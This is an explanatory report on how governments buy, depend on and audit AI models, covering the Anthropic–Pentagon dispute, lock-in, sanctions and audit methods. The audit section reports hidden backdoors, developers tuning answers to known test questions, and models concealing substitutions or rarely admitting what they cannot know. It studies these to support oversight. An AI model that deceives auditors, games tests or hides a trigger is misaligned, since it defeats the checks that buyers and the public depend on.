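In 2026 a disagreement over a usage policy became a court case. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

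Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the appeals court's opinion:

- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.
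- On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk".
- On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

The department wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose, which would leave Congress and the courts, rather than a supplier, to set the limits. It also designated Anthropic a security risk because it feared the company could alter Claude to prevent it from performing military tasks that the department considered authorised. Anthropic wanted assurances against the two uses it had prohibited. In court, it argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's legal powers.

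The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department on the other designation, which the department had made under a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "had ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

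Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported for the Associated Press that the ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. Although the department treats the company as a security risk, other parts of the government can still buy from it, and GSA's new agreement, which followed about a month after the ruling, offers them Claude at a discount.

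The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" what Anthropic might do to Claude's design, which is a lower bar than proof that the company had interfered with the model. The court did not have to decide whether a company should be able to forbid surveillance or autonomous weapons. The opinion shows why a contract term may not be enough for a military buyer, since Anthropic would still have trained the next version of Claude even if it had signed the "all lawful uses" clause.

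Each side has a reasonable democratic argument. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them, so it is odd for a company to decide what an elected government may lawfully do. But the law may lag behind what AI makes possible. If Congress has not yet considered a new form of surveillance, an "any lawful use" term leaves the decision to the executive, and a supplier's refusal may be the only outside check. That check is unreliable because the government can buy from a competitor with looser terms. Legislation on the disputed uses would bind the department whichever model it bought.

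### Letting a public panel choose the model

Frazier and Reddie want the public to have some say over models' values without leaving them to either companies or the administration in office. They propose to score each model on "public reasoning fidelity", meaning how closely its conclusions and its reasons match those of a representative group of citizens. The process would have several steps:

1. A committee for each field, such as policing or the courts, writes hypothetical cases and keeps them secret until the test. For each case it prepares a record of the facts and the competing arguments.
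2. Officials draw a panel by lot, adjusted so that it resembles the relevant population.
3. The panel studies the record, decides each case and gives its reasons.
4. The models receive the same material and do the same.
5. The committee compares each model with the panel on two points: whether it reached a similar outcome, and whether its reasoning reflected the same concerns, priorities and limits.

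A model that reached the panel's conclusion for reasons the panel rejected would score lower than one that matched both its conclusion and its reasons. The best match in each field would get a significant preference in purchasing, so the police and the army might end up with different models. Congress would create a Commission on Public AI Use within the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run the process. To protect the commission from political capture, Frazier and Reddie borrow rules from the US Sentencing Commission. No party could hold more than a bare majority of seats, members would serve staggered six-year terms, and the president could remove them only for cause.

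Frazier and Reddie discuss several weaknesses themselves. The score rewards similarity to the public, including the public's mistakes. Once it affects sales, developers will train for it, and a model may learn to cater to common opinion instead of reasoning well. There is no single public view to match on abortion or immigration, so they suggest testing whether a model can present each side fairly. Most people have no settled view on bank capital rules, so the panel would depend on the expert committee's account of the facts, much as citizens' assemblies in Ireland and British Columbia relied on experts.

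The selection of the panel is less secure than they suggest. They write that no one can pack a lottery, but somebody has to decide who is eligible for it. For immigration courts, they want the panel to reflect the communities that appear there. Another administration might insist on a sample of all citizens and get quite different answers, even if the draw were equally honest.

The commission would also face technical problems. If it tests a closed model through an API, it sends the secret cases to the developer's servers, so it would need strict terms on storage or a fresh set of cases for every round. The score also depends on the reasons a model writes down, which may not have produced its answer. Developers replace models so often that a panel's result could be out of date within months, although the commission could reuse the panel's answers as long as the cases stayed secret.

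The proposal is more convincing as a source of information than as a way to award contracts. Towards the end of their essay, Frazier and Reddie describe the aim more modestly, saying that institutions should know when a model's reasoning diverges from the public's and judge whether the difference is justified. A court might have a good reason to prefer a model whose reasoning differs from most people's, because the law sometimes differs from public opinion. Publishing the comparison would require the court to give that reason.

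### What a buyer can negotiate

The drafts of GSA's clause show how much a powerful customer can demand. GSA published the first draft on March 6, 2026, shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". According to *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, that draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", overriding the supplier's own safety policies. Industry objected strongly, and the June draft added protection for trade secrets, a limit on what suppliers could owe for decommissioning, and a chance for them to correct a fault before the government ended a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

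After receiving more than 75 further comments, GSA set the decommissioning limit at 25% of the affected order and softened the neutrality duty in the final version. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the final version would work in practice. GSA oversees more than $126 billion in federal contracts and still made these concessions, so a small country buying from the same companies should probably expect to make more.

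Buyers can often get better terms on the service around the model, such as where it runs, whether the supplier may train on the agency's data, how long the supplier keeps records and how much notice it gives before a change. A large customer may also get exceptions to a usage policy, as the Department of Defense did before the dispute. The supplier normally keeps the weights, controls the original training and decides when to retire a version. It also decides which of its own test results to publish.

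Buying through another company weakens the agency's position further. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft would have required the firm to certify that the AI developer behind its tool complied with the whole clause, although the firm's only agreement with that developer was a set of standard online terms it could not negotiate. The final clause requires the contractor to use best efforts to check subcontractors. When an outside developer retires a model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and try to provide the successor once it becomes available, but it cannot delay the retirement.

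Zava advises buyers to try out all the rights on offer before they sign, by calling the successor model, running a test on the live system, retrieving a log and asking what a deletion record will contain. An agency also needs its own collection of past cases with agreed answers. Without one, it could spend most of a 30-day evaluation period deciding what to test.

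## How hard is it to leave a supplier, and what happens if one cuts off service?

A government can become dependent on an AI supplier slowly, as each new instruction, stored document and working habit makes switching more expensive. The supplier can then raise its prices or worsen its terms without losing the customer. A government can also lose a service suddenly, because of sanctions, a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a technical failure. Money and planning can reduce slow dependence over a few years, but they are little help to an office whose service is suddenly cut off unless it has already prepared a replacement.

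### How lock-in builds up

Public bodies are most familiar with lock-in from ordinary software. In 2026 the French National Assembly held an inquiry into the country's digital dependence. Emmanuel Marcovitch of the Court of Auditors testified that Broadcom changed the terms after it bought VMware, whose software lets one physical server do the work of several (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 4*, 2026). Some customers' licence prices rose as much as sevenfold, he said, and the French state's financial computing agency, AIFE, paid 35% more despite having a multi-year contract.

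AIFE also considered replacing SAP, the software behind the state's accounts, when a new version required a large migration anyway. Its simulations showed that changing supplier would add 110% to 160% to the cost, or €64 million. SAP is a German company, so buying European software does not by itself prevent lock-in.

Lock-in to a language model often starts with its instructions. A team writes them by trial and error against one model, adding a line whenever the answers are too long or miss an exception. Another model may ignore that line or follow it too literally. Tests can be just as specific to one model, because a team that has built them around its typical mistakes may overlook those of another.

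Fine-tuned models are harder to move. An agency that tunes a closed model on the supplier's servers keeps its training examples but usually cannot download the tuned weights. Even a downloaded LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained for, because it adjusts that model's particular weights. To switch models, the agency has to train a new adapter on the saved examples.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software, also make it harder to leave a supplier. An agent that books appointments needs a description of the booking system, permission to use it and rules on when to ask a person. Open standards for connecting tools reduce how much of this setup an institution has to rewrite when it switches models, but the new model may still use the right tool at the wrong moment. The institution also has to replace any tools that run only on the old supplier's platform,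 such as its file search.

Stored data can delay a move by months. France's health data platform chose Microsoft's cloud because it could start there quickly. Marcovitch said the choice later hampered the platform's development, and that a simpler sovereign service would probably have had a smoother start. In April 2026 the platform picked the French company Scaleway to replace Microsoft, with the move due between late 2026 and early 2027, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026). France has set the fee for transferring data between cloud companies at zero, but the customer still has to reorganise the data for the new supplier.

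An assistant built into office software already has access to a user's e-mail, calendar and files. A rival assistant needs a connector to each of them and must respect the same access rights. The supplier may also sell the software and the assistant for one price, in which case dropping the assistant saves little money. David Amiel, the French minister, told the inquiry that 90% of the state's spending on office software goes to non-European companies, chiefly Microsoft.

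Staff habits also make switching harder, because people learn how to phrase requests for one model and which of its answers to distrust. Officials can change these habits if the replacement is good enough. French officials once used WhatsApp and Telegram at work, and the state gradually moved them to its own messaging service, Tchap. Amiel said the state could ban Teams and Zoom in 2027 because its own video service had reached the same standard.

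Low introductory prices, like the $1 offers to US agencies, encourage customers to build these ties before they know what the service will cost. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) that AI companies spend heavily at first because they know they can raise prices and margins once they have captured the market. Mensch has an interest in warning against American rivals, but any company that has to repay investors has the same incentive, including Mistral.

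### Moving one service twice

Suppose a ministry runs a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about passports, taxes and housing benefit. It searches 20,000 official pages, looks up appointment times and uses a commercial model through an API. The ministry first moves the chatbot to another supplier's commercial model, then to an open-weight model on its own machines.

| Part of the service | From one API to another | From the second API to the ministry's machines |
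|---|---|---|
| Connection | Change keys, request format and error handling | Connect to the ministry's inference server |
| Instructions | Rewrite and retest | Rewrite again, often more explicitly for a smaller model |
| Document index | Rebuild if it relies on the first supplier's indexing model | Rebuild if it relies on the second supplier's |
| Appointment tool | Adapt its description and test when the model uses it | Do the same again |
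| Fine-tuned version, if any | Retrain from saved examples | Retrain and keep the weights |
| Safety filters | Replace the first supplier's filters | Choose and run the ministry's own |
| Test questions | Keep them, but check all the new answers | Do the same, and test speed at busy times |
| Approvals | New contract, privacy review and security review | New hosting contract and security approval |
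| Daily operation | Little change | Add chips, updates, monitoring and staff on call |

Rebuilding the index needs little computing. If the pages make 100,000 passages of 500 tokens each, a model has to process 50 million tokens. Mensch told the inquiry that input to one of Mistral's models costs €1 per million tokens, and at that price the job would cost €50. The ministry could avoid this job by using its own open-weight indexing model from the beginning.

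Checking the answers takes much longer. An official who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 test answers needs about 83 hours, and has to repeat some of the work whenever the team changes the instructions. The second move also gives the ministry permanent duties that its suppliers used to perform. An agency with no technical staff may find it easier to change suppliers every few years than to host its own model.

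### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The best-known case of suddenly losing a service involves e-mail, not a language model. In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

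Microsoft responded that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions can be true, since one person can lose an account while the institution keeps its service. But Microsoft did not make clear who had decided to disconnect Khan.

In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from a company owned by the German government. By September 2026 the court had decided to stop using every IT system owned by a company under US jurisdiction, according to *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews.

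European suppliers were not always a safe alternative. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure e-mail, stopped working for the International Criminal Court because it feared US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). A European company may depend on American customers, software or banks, so an institution that checks only where a supplier is based can miss much of its exposure to US sanctions.

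On October 9, 2026, the United States announced sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. Earlier measures had targeted 13 current and former staff members (Gore-Langton, *Trump administration sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to ban transactions with the court, "crippling its ability to operate". The new measures take effect after six months (The Hague Insider, *US sanctions against ICC to take effect in six months*, 2026).

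The US Treasury made an exception for software on the same day. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) reproduces the announcement of a licence for transactions related to "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". American IT companies may keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's enterprise software, with no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet summarising a Dutch newspaper, but its account fits the licence's official title.

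So the court did not lose all its American software in October, but it keeps that software under a licence from a government that wants to cripple the court and can revoke the licence. The licence's title does not mention AI, so an institution in the same position would have to ask lawyers whether it covers a language model. The sanctions also threatened the court's banking arrangements. The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026) reports that in November the Dutch foreign minister called finding a solution "challenging". A court that cannot pay its suppliers may lose their services even if the law allows them to continue.

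The Netherlands is testing a replacement for Microsoft software that runs on the open-source system NixOS. Haslam (2026), in *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*, reports that the first release is due at the end of 2027. A government that begins such a project after receiving a sanctions notice will probably finish too late.

### Limits on access to new models

A developer can also keep a new model from most customers even when no sanctions apply. In spring 2026 Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release because it was so effective at attacking software. At Mensch's hearing in May, Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, said that the head of France's cybersecurity agency had not used the model himself. Parliament was therefore asking Mensch, whose company competes with Anthropic, how powerful the model was, though others at the agency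 may have had access to it.

Mensch accused an American competitor of "marketing by fear" and said Mistral's models could find all the flaws credited to Mythos. He was promoting his own product, but similar abilities did spread quickly. By September an American AI developer had reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A state without access to Mythos could therefore download a model with similar ability at this task about five months later. Many states would hesitate to use it, because Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted companies.

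China might also restrict overseas access to its most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered doing so. Such a rule would affect only versions that foreign users have not yet downloaded.

### What open weights leave unsolved

A government that holds a model's weights still depends on others for the rest of the system. Most chips and servers come from the United States and Asia, and Marcovitch told the inquiry that neither France nor Europe has sovereignty over hardware. Installed chips would keep working after an export ban, but the government could struggle to replace them when they fail or to add more when demand grows.

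If a government rents machines from a cloud host, the choice of host matters as much as the choice of model. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets an American judge in a criminal investigation demand data from a provider based in the United States, even if the data is stored abroad. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, argued that a European office is therefore not enough to make a cloud sovereign. Buyers should also check who controls the company and whether foreign law can reach the data. Mistral would gain from such a rule, but the argument is sound.

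Integrators, the companies that install and adapt software, can become just as hard to replace. Amiel said endless custom projects had made the state too dependent on contractors, and promised to bring several hundred digital jobs in-house from 2027. Marcovitch thought the state's needs and budget made it unrealistic to bring all the work in-house. A ministry can at least keep enough expertise to understand its own system and brief a new contractor.

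An institution that uses an open-weight model still depends partly on the original developer, who decides whether to publish another version and on what terms. France chose a domestic developer, Mistral, for its Assistant. But in a July 2026 written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Valentin objected that Mistral's main investors are not European.

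Mensch had given the inquiry a more precise figure in May, saying that venture capital firms hold less than 30% of Mistral. He said he would have been delighted to accept European firms, but there were none. When the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether Americans could buy the company, Mensch said it refuses such offers and plans to list its shares eventually.

A stake below 30% does not usually give control, although investors can negotiate vetoes, which Mensch did not discuss. A stock market listing would not necessarily keep Mistral French, because foreign investors could buy the shares. If a foreign company took over Mistral, France could lose its influence over later versions of the models, and perhaps the support contract as well.

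Mensch described sovereignty as bargaining power. A country that makes and exports some digital services can withhold them in a dispute. He did not claim that Europe could do without foreign suppliers. Bargaining power is a more realistic goal than self-sufficiency for most countries, but it would not have helped the ICC, which has nothing to export.

### The case for and against Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get US companies "addicted" to the models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that spread through rural America before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

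According to the report, companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash, a food delivery company, said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them.

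A public body could make the same case. If it runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba cannot see its requests, raise the price of that version or switch it off. The committees accept that hosting in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A foreign ministry may be less likely to lose service with a downloaded Chinese model than with an American model it can reach only through an API.

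Access to later versions is less secure. The committees say that Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A customer that refuses the new terms will fall behind unless another developer offers a good replacement.

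DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model would take six months, about as long as the 180 days the US Department of Defense allowed its staff to remove Claude. The estimate covers a model embedded in a larger system, so a simple text-sorting tool might take far less time. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees predict a wider removal would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this prediction mainly on the comparison with telecoms equipment. DoorDash's figure is better evidence for a single system, but it is the company's own estimate.

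Unlike Huawei's network equipment, which needs updates from its maker, a downloaded model can run without any contact with its developer. But models are harder to remove in another respect, because a company can adapt and rename one and build it into a product without mentioning where it came from. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and spending records are little help when the models are free. A ministry should therefore ask its software suppliers which models they use.

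The committees also warn that a Chinese model's behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Self-hosting does not remove this risk, which is greater for a model that writes software or controls other systems than for one that sorts letters by subject. In their example from South Korea, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several banks and other financial firms. That is a different danger, because a bank that refuses to use DeepSeek is just as exposed to such an attack.

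### Preparing to leave

A gateway like the French government's lets an agency switch models without rewriting its application, but the agency still has to write instructions and tests for each model. The gateway can also become a point of failure, so the agency needs a second copy of it and staff who understand its configuration.

Lu and colleagues advise governments to spread their dependence across software vendors, chips, experts and energy suppliers. If their failures were unrelated, two services that are each unavailable 1% of the time would be down together only 0.01% of the time, but their failures may be related. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, held 88% of the market for business API access to models. A foreign government that splits its work between two of them is better protected against a technical fault or a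 price rise, but not against a US sanction that covers both.

Exit clauses work best when an agency has gradually come to depend on a supplier. A useful clause requires the supplier to hand over the agency's instructions, logs, files and training examples in common formats and to keep the old service running at a fixed price during the move. It also bars the supplier from deleting data until the agency confirms that the copies work. The supplier may be unable to honour these terms if a sanction makes it illegal to serve the agency, so the agency should export its material regularly instead of waiting for the contract to end.

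Amiel has asked each French ministry to write a plan in 2026 for ending its critical dependencies. The plan must cover seven areas, including AI. He told the inquiry that buyers should consider not only a supplier's nationality but also how easily they could reverse a decision or replace a product, and whether the service would keep working in a crisis. These criteria are sensible, but a ministry can only find out whether it meets them by trying to switch.

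To compare models, an agency needs test questions that do not depend on any supplier. It can store each question in an ordinary file with the relevant law, the points a correct answer must contain and the mistakes it would not accept. Using the old model's answers as the standard would penalise a new model for different wording. The set should also be large enough to detect a rise in errors. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 questions and an error rate of 5%, the margin is three percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a rise to 7%. With 1,000 questions, it is about 1.4 points.

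Only a fallback that is already installed can replace a service immediately. For the ministry's chatbot, this could be a small open-weight model with its weights, server software and document index stored on machines the main supplier does not control. The fallback could do less than the main chatbot, for example by answering common questions about passports and referring harder benefit cases to staff, if enough staff are available.

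The ministry should switch real traffic to the fallback several times a year, at first during quiet hours. These drills show whether the machines can handle the load and whether staff know what to do. They can also reveal forgotten dependencies, such as a login service that still runs on the main supplier's cloud.

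## What can an outsider check in each kind of model?

People other than the supplier, such as state auditors, experts working for a court, journalists or the staff of an opposition party, may want to examine a model that a government uses. What they can find out depends on whether they can only send the model prompts or can also study its weights, its training data and code, or the records of the service built on it.

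| Access | Checks it permits | Checks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Testing for errors and bias; noticing that a model has changed | Examining internal computations; searching the training data; repeating an old answer once the supplier retires the version |
| Weights | All tests by question and answer; examining internal computations; rerunning an old version | Searching the training data |
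| Training data and code | Searching for a source; finding harmful text or leaked test questions; tracing a fault to a decision in training | Seeing how an institution uses the model |
| Records of the deployed system | Establishing which version, instructions and documents produced an answer | Testing how the model would have treated somebody else |

The type of model does not by itself determine how much access outsiders get. For example, a vendor can let an inspector examine closed weights, and a ministry can keep its logs secret even if it runs a fully open model.

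### Questions and answers

Anyone with an account can question a closed model. To test for bias, a researcher can write two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, submit each many times and compare how often the model recommends an interview. This tests the service as customers get it, including any filters the vendor has added.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than asking a model questions and reading its answers. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so questions can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. They are especially likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The result also depends on which questions are asked, and a developer who knows them can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying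 fault. With only this access, an auditor cannot test the model separately from its filters or rely on the reasons it gives for its answers.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of leading closed models relied mainly on asking the model questions and examining its answers. They want auditors to have deeper access whenever an audit has to be thorough, and every audit report to state what access the auditors had. Vendors could meet the second request with very little effort, and without that information a reader cannot judge how much weight to give an audit that found no problems.

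*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to question-and-answer tests, presenting them as the minimum for any informative audit. The tests are easy to repeat, carry less risk of leaking secrets than deeper access does, and produce results from the system itself instead of its documentation. The two papers are compatible because both allow deeper access where the stakes justify it.

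These advantages depend on the tester getting the same model as everyone else. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers with API access often cannot verify which version they are testing or whether it matches the one customers use. The vendor may also monitor their tests and can withdraw their access.

### Amsterdam's comparison of 31 models

A public body can compare models mostly by asking them questions and assessing the answers. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., August 2026) did this with 31 models for government work in Dutch. Samson and Gornishka work for the City of Amsterdam, which wanted a basis for choosing models.

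The team first asked a board of nine city experts, including AI policymakers, project managers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer, which values mattered most. Seven completed a questionnaire, answering an open question and then rating ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion the top mark and five gave it to factuality, while cost averaged 3.7. In the discussion that followed, the experts said they could accept a model that failed to answer as long as it was honest about its limits, so the team made honesty a separate measure.

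The team also interviewed 18 staff members, who found ordinary benchmark scores meaningless for their work, and surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot. The chatbot users cared most about quality and factuality, and much less than the experts did about inclusion and sustainability. Samson and colleagues used the survey mainly to check that they had missed nothing, so the final list follows the experts. All three groups were city staff, so residents had no say in the list.

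The team turned the values into these measures:

- For factuality, the models answered Dutch translations of three standard sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 questions from each.
- For honesty, they received 530 Dutch requests that they could not or should not simply answer, for example because a premise was false or information was missing. Three AI judges decided whether each response admitted the problem.
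- For social bias, they answered questions that invite stereotypes about age and disability, and made simulated hiring decisions in which the applicant's gender or origin varied.
- For energy and cost, the team measured or estimated the amount per 1,000 requests.
- For training data, it gave each model a label (open, described or closed) instead of a score.

It also tested how well the models simplified and summarised text, two tasks that staff often do. The table shows the results for six models.

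| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Energy per 1,000 requests | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 76% | 14% | Unknown | Closed |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73% | 43% | Unknown | Closed |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 72% | 30% | 53 Wh | Closed |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70% | 41% | 12 Wh | Closed |
| Olmo 2 32B (Ai2) | 63% | 38% | 69 Wh | Open |
| Apertus 70B | 56% | 42% | 57 Wh | Open |

No model was best at everything. GPT-5 scored highest on knowledge, but its answers seldom acknowledged what it could not know. Samson and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards confident answers. They call GPT-5 the least honest model, although four smaller models have lower honesty scores in their results. Even the answers from GPT-4o, which had the highest honesty score, acknowledged its limits less than half the time. When the team asked Apertus 70B who the first female prime minister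 of the Netherlands was, its answer named Dries van Agt, a man, before eventually stating that there had not been one.

Some of the scores support Casper and colleagues' warning that the choice of questions affects the result. Google's Gemma 3 27B showed a gender gap of 23 percentage points in one version of the hiring test and none in the version that used names. The published score averages the two. A gap of zero may not be reassuring, because a model that recommends every applicant would also have no gap. GPT-5 scored 0.34 for its summaries of one set of news articles and 0.66 for another, while most models scored about 0.65 on both. Missing or cut-off answers might explain the low score better than poor writing.

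Amsterdam put the same questions to closed and open models. It ran the open ones on a rented Nvidia H100 chip and used dedicated copies of the closed ones in Microsoft's cloud. It could not measure energy use for the seven models it accessed only as commercial services. It left out models whose suppliers' data terms broke its rules or that its cloud did not yet offer, and the comparison includes neither Claude nor Gemini. Newer versions have since replaced many of the models tested.

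Samson and colleagues recommend using the results to draw up a shortlist, then testing the shortlisted models on the actual task. The bias tests cover only four of the sixteen protected grounds that Amsterdam recognises. The team did not test safety, or answers based on the city's own documents, which the experts had asked for.

### Has the supplier changed the model?

A test result is only useful while the model stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), French researchers describe a cheap way to detect changes that a supplier has not announced. Some APIs return, with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest candidates. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply and recorded these numbers. They then compared each run of 24 requests with the next:

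*S* = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one at xAI's 14. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the suspected changes, partly because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models. Published weights therefore do not guarantee a stable service when someone else runs the model.

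No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Some of the 37 changes may have been to chips or server software rather than the model, but these can still matter to an agency if the answers it gets change.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return log probabilities. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It uses inputs for which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral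 model to a larger one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year, so any audit office could afford them. An alarm shows only that something has changed, so the agency then has to rerun its own test cases to see whether the change matters.

Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model.

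A dishonest provider could also answer some requests with a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to hide this, such as recognising test questions or switching models on only a random selection of requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. The resellers' answers often differed from those of the official services, and some endpoints showed signs of running a different model from the one advertised. A ministry is unlikely to buy from such a reseller, but a subcontractor might.

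Partial substitution is easier to catch with an open-weight model, because the tester can compare the answers with the genuine one. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies describes a test that runs the genuine model over each answer and measures how surprising it finds every token:

*z* = sum of (surprise − expected surprise) ÷ √(sum of the variances)

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. An answer with *z* above 3 is unlikely to come from the genuine model. The test first adjusts for settings that honest providers often change, then counts the answers still above 3. The company tried it on 16 combinations of models and settings, using 200 requests, with 10% of the answers coming from a substitute. In 13 combinations, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. But in one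 combination it never detected an older release of the same model. Nobody can apply this test to a closed model without the vendor's weights.

### What the weights add

An institution that stores a model's weights can also store a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Years later, an auditor can use the checksum to confirm that the files are the ones the institution used. If the institution used the model through an API, the auditor has to trust that the version name still refers to the same model, and the supplier may no longer offer that version.

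The same files may still produce a different answer. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much. If the model gives token *i* a score *s*, then

probability of token *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ sum of e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*

At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. But the scores vary slightly, because a server processes several people's requests together and may use different chips each time. Chauvin and colleagues saw this in GPT-4.1, whose log probabilities for the same one-letter request fluctuated over two weeks.

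Rerunning a disputed case many times is therefore more useful than trying to reproduce the original output exactly. Suppose a model advised an official to refuse a benefit. If it gives the same advice in 97 of 100 reruns, the refusal reflects how that version treats such a case. If it does so in only 55, the model was almost as likely to give different advice. To run this test, the institution needs to have kept the model's weights, server software and settings.

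The weights also let researchers study the calculations inside the model, which Casper and colleagues call white-box access. Researchers can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the answer, which lets them find failures much more efficiently than by guessing. They can retrain a copy on a few examples to find out whether it has harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. They can also look for information about a user in the model's internal signals. Casper and colleagues suggest using this to check whether a model tells people what they want to hear. If a classifier trained on those signals cannot tell whether a user said they were liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to adapt its answers to their politics.

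Evidence that a benefits model registers a claimant's nationality is hard to interpret, because the model may not use that information in its advice. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analysed a large model. A claimant cannot find out why the agency refused the benefit by inspecting the model's 70 billion parameters.

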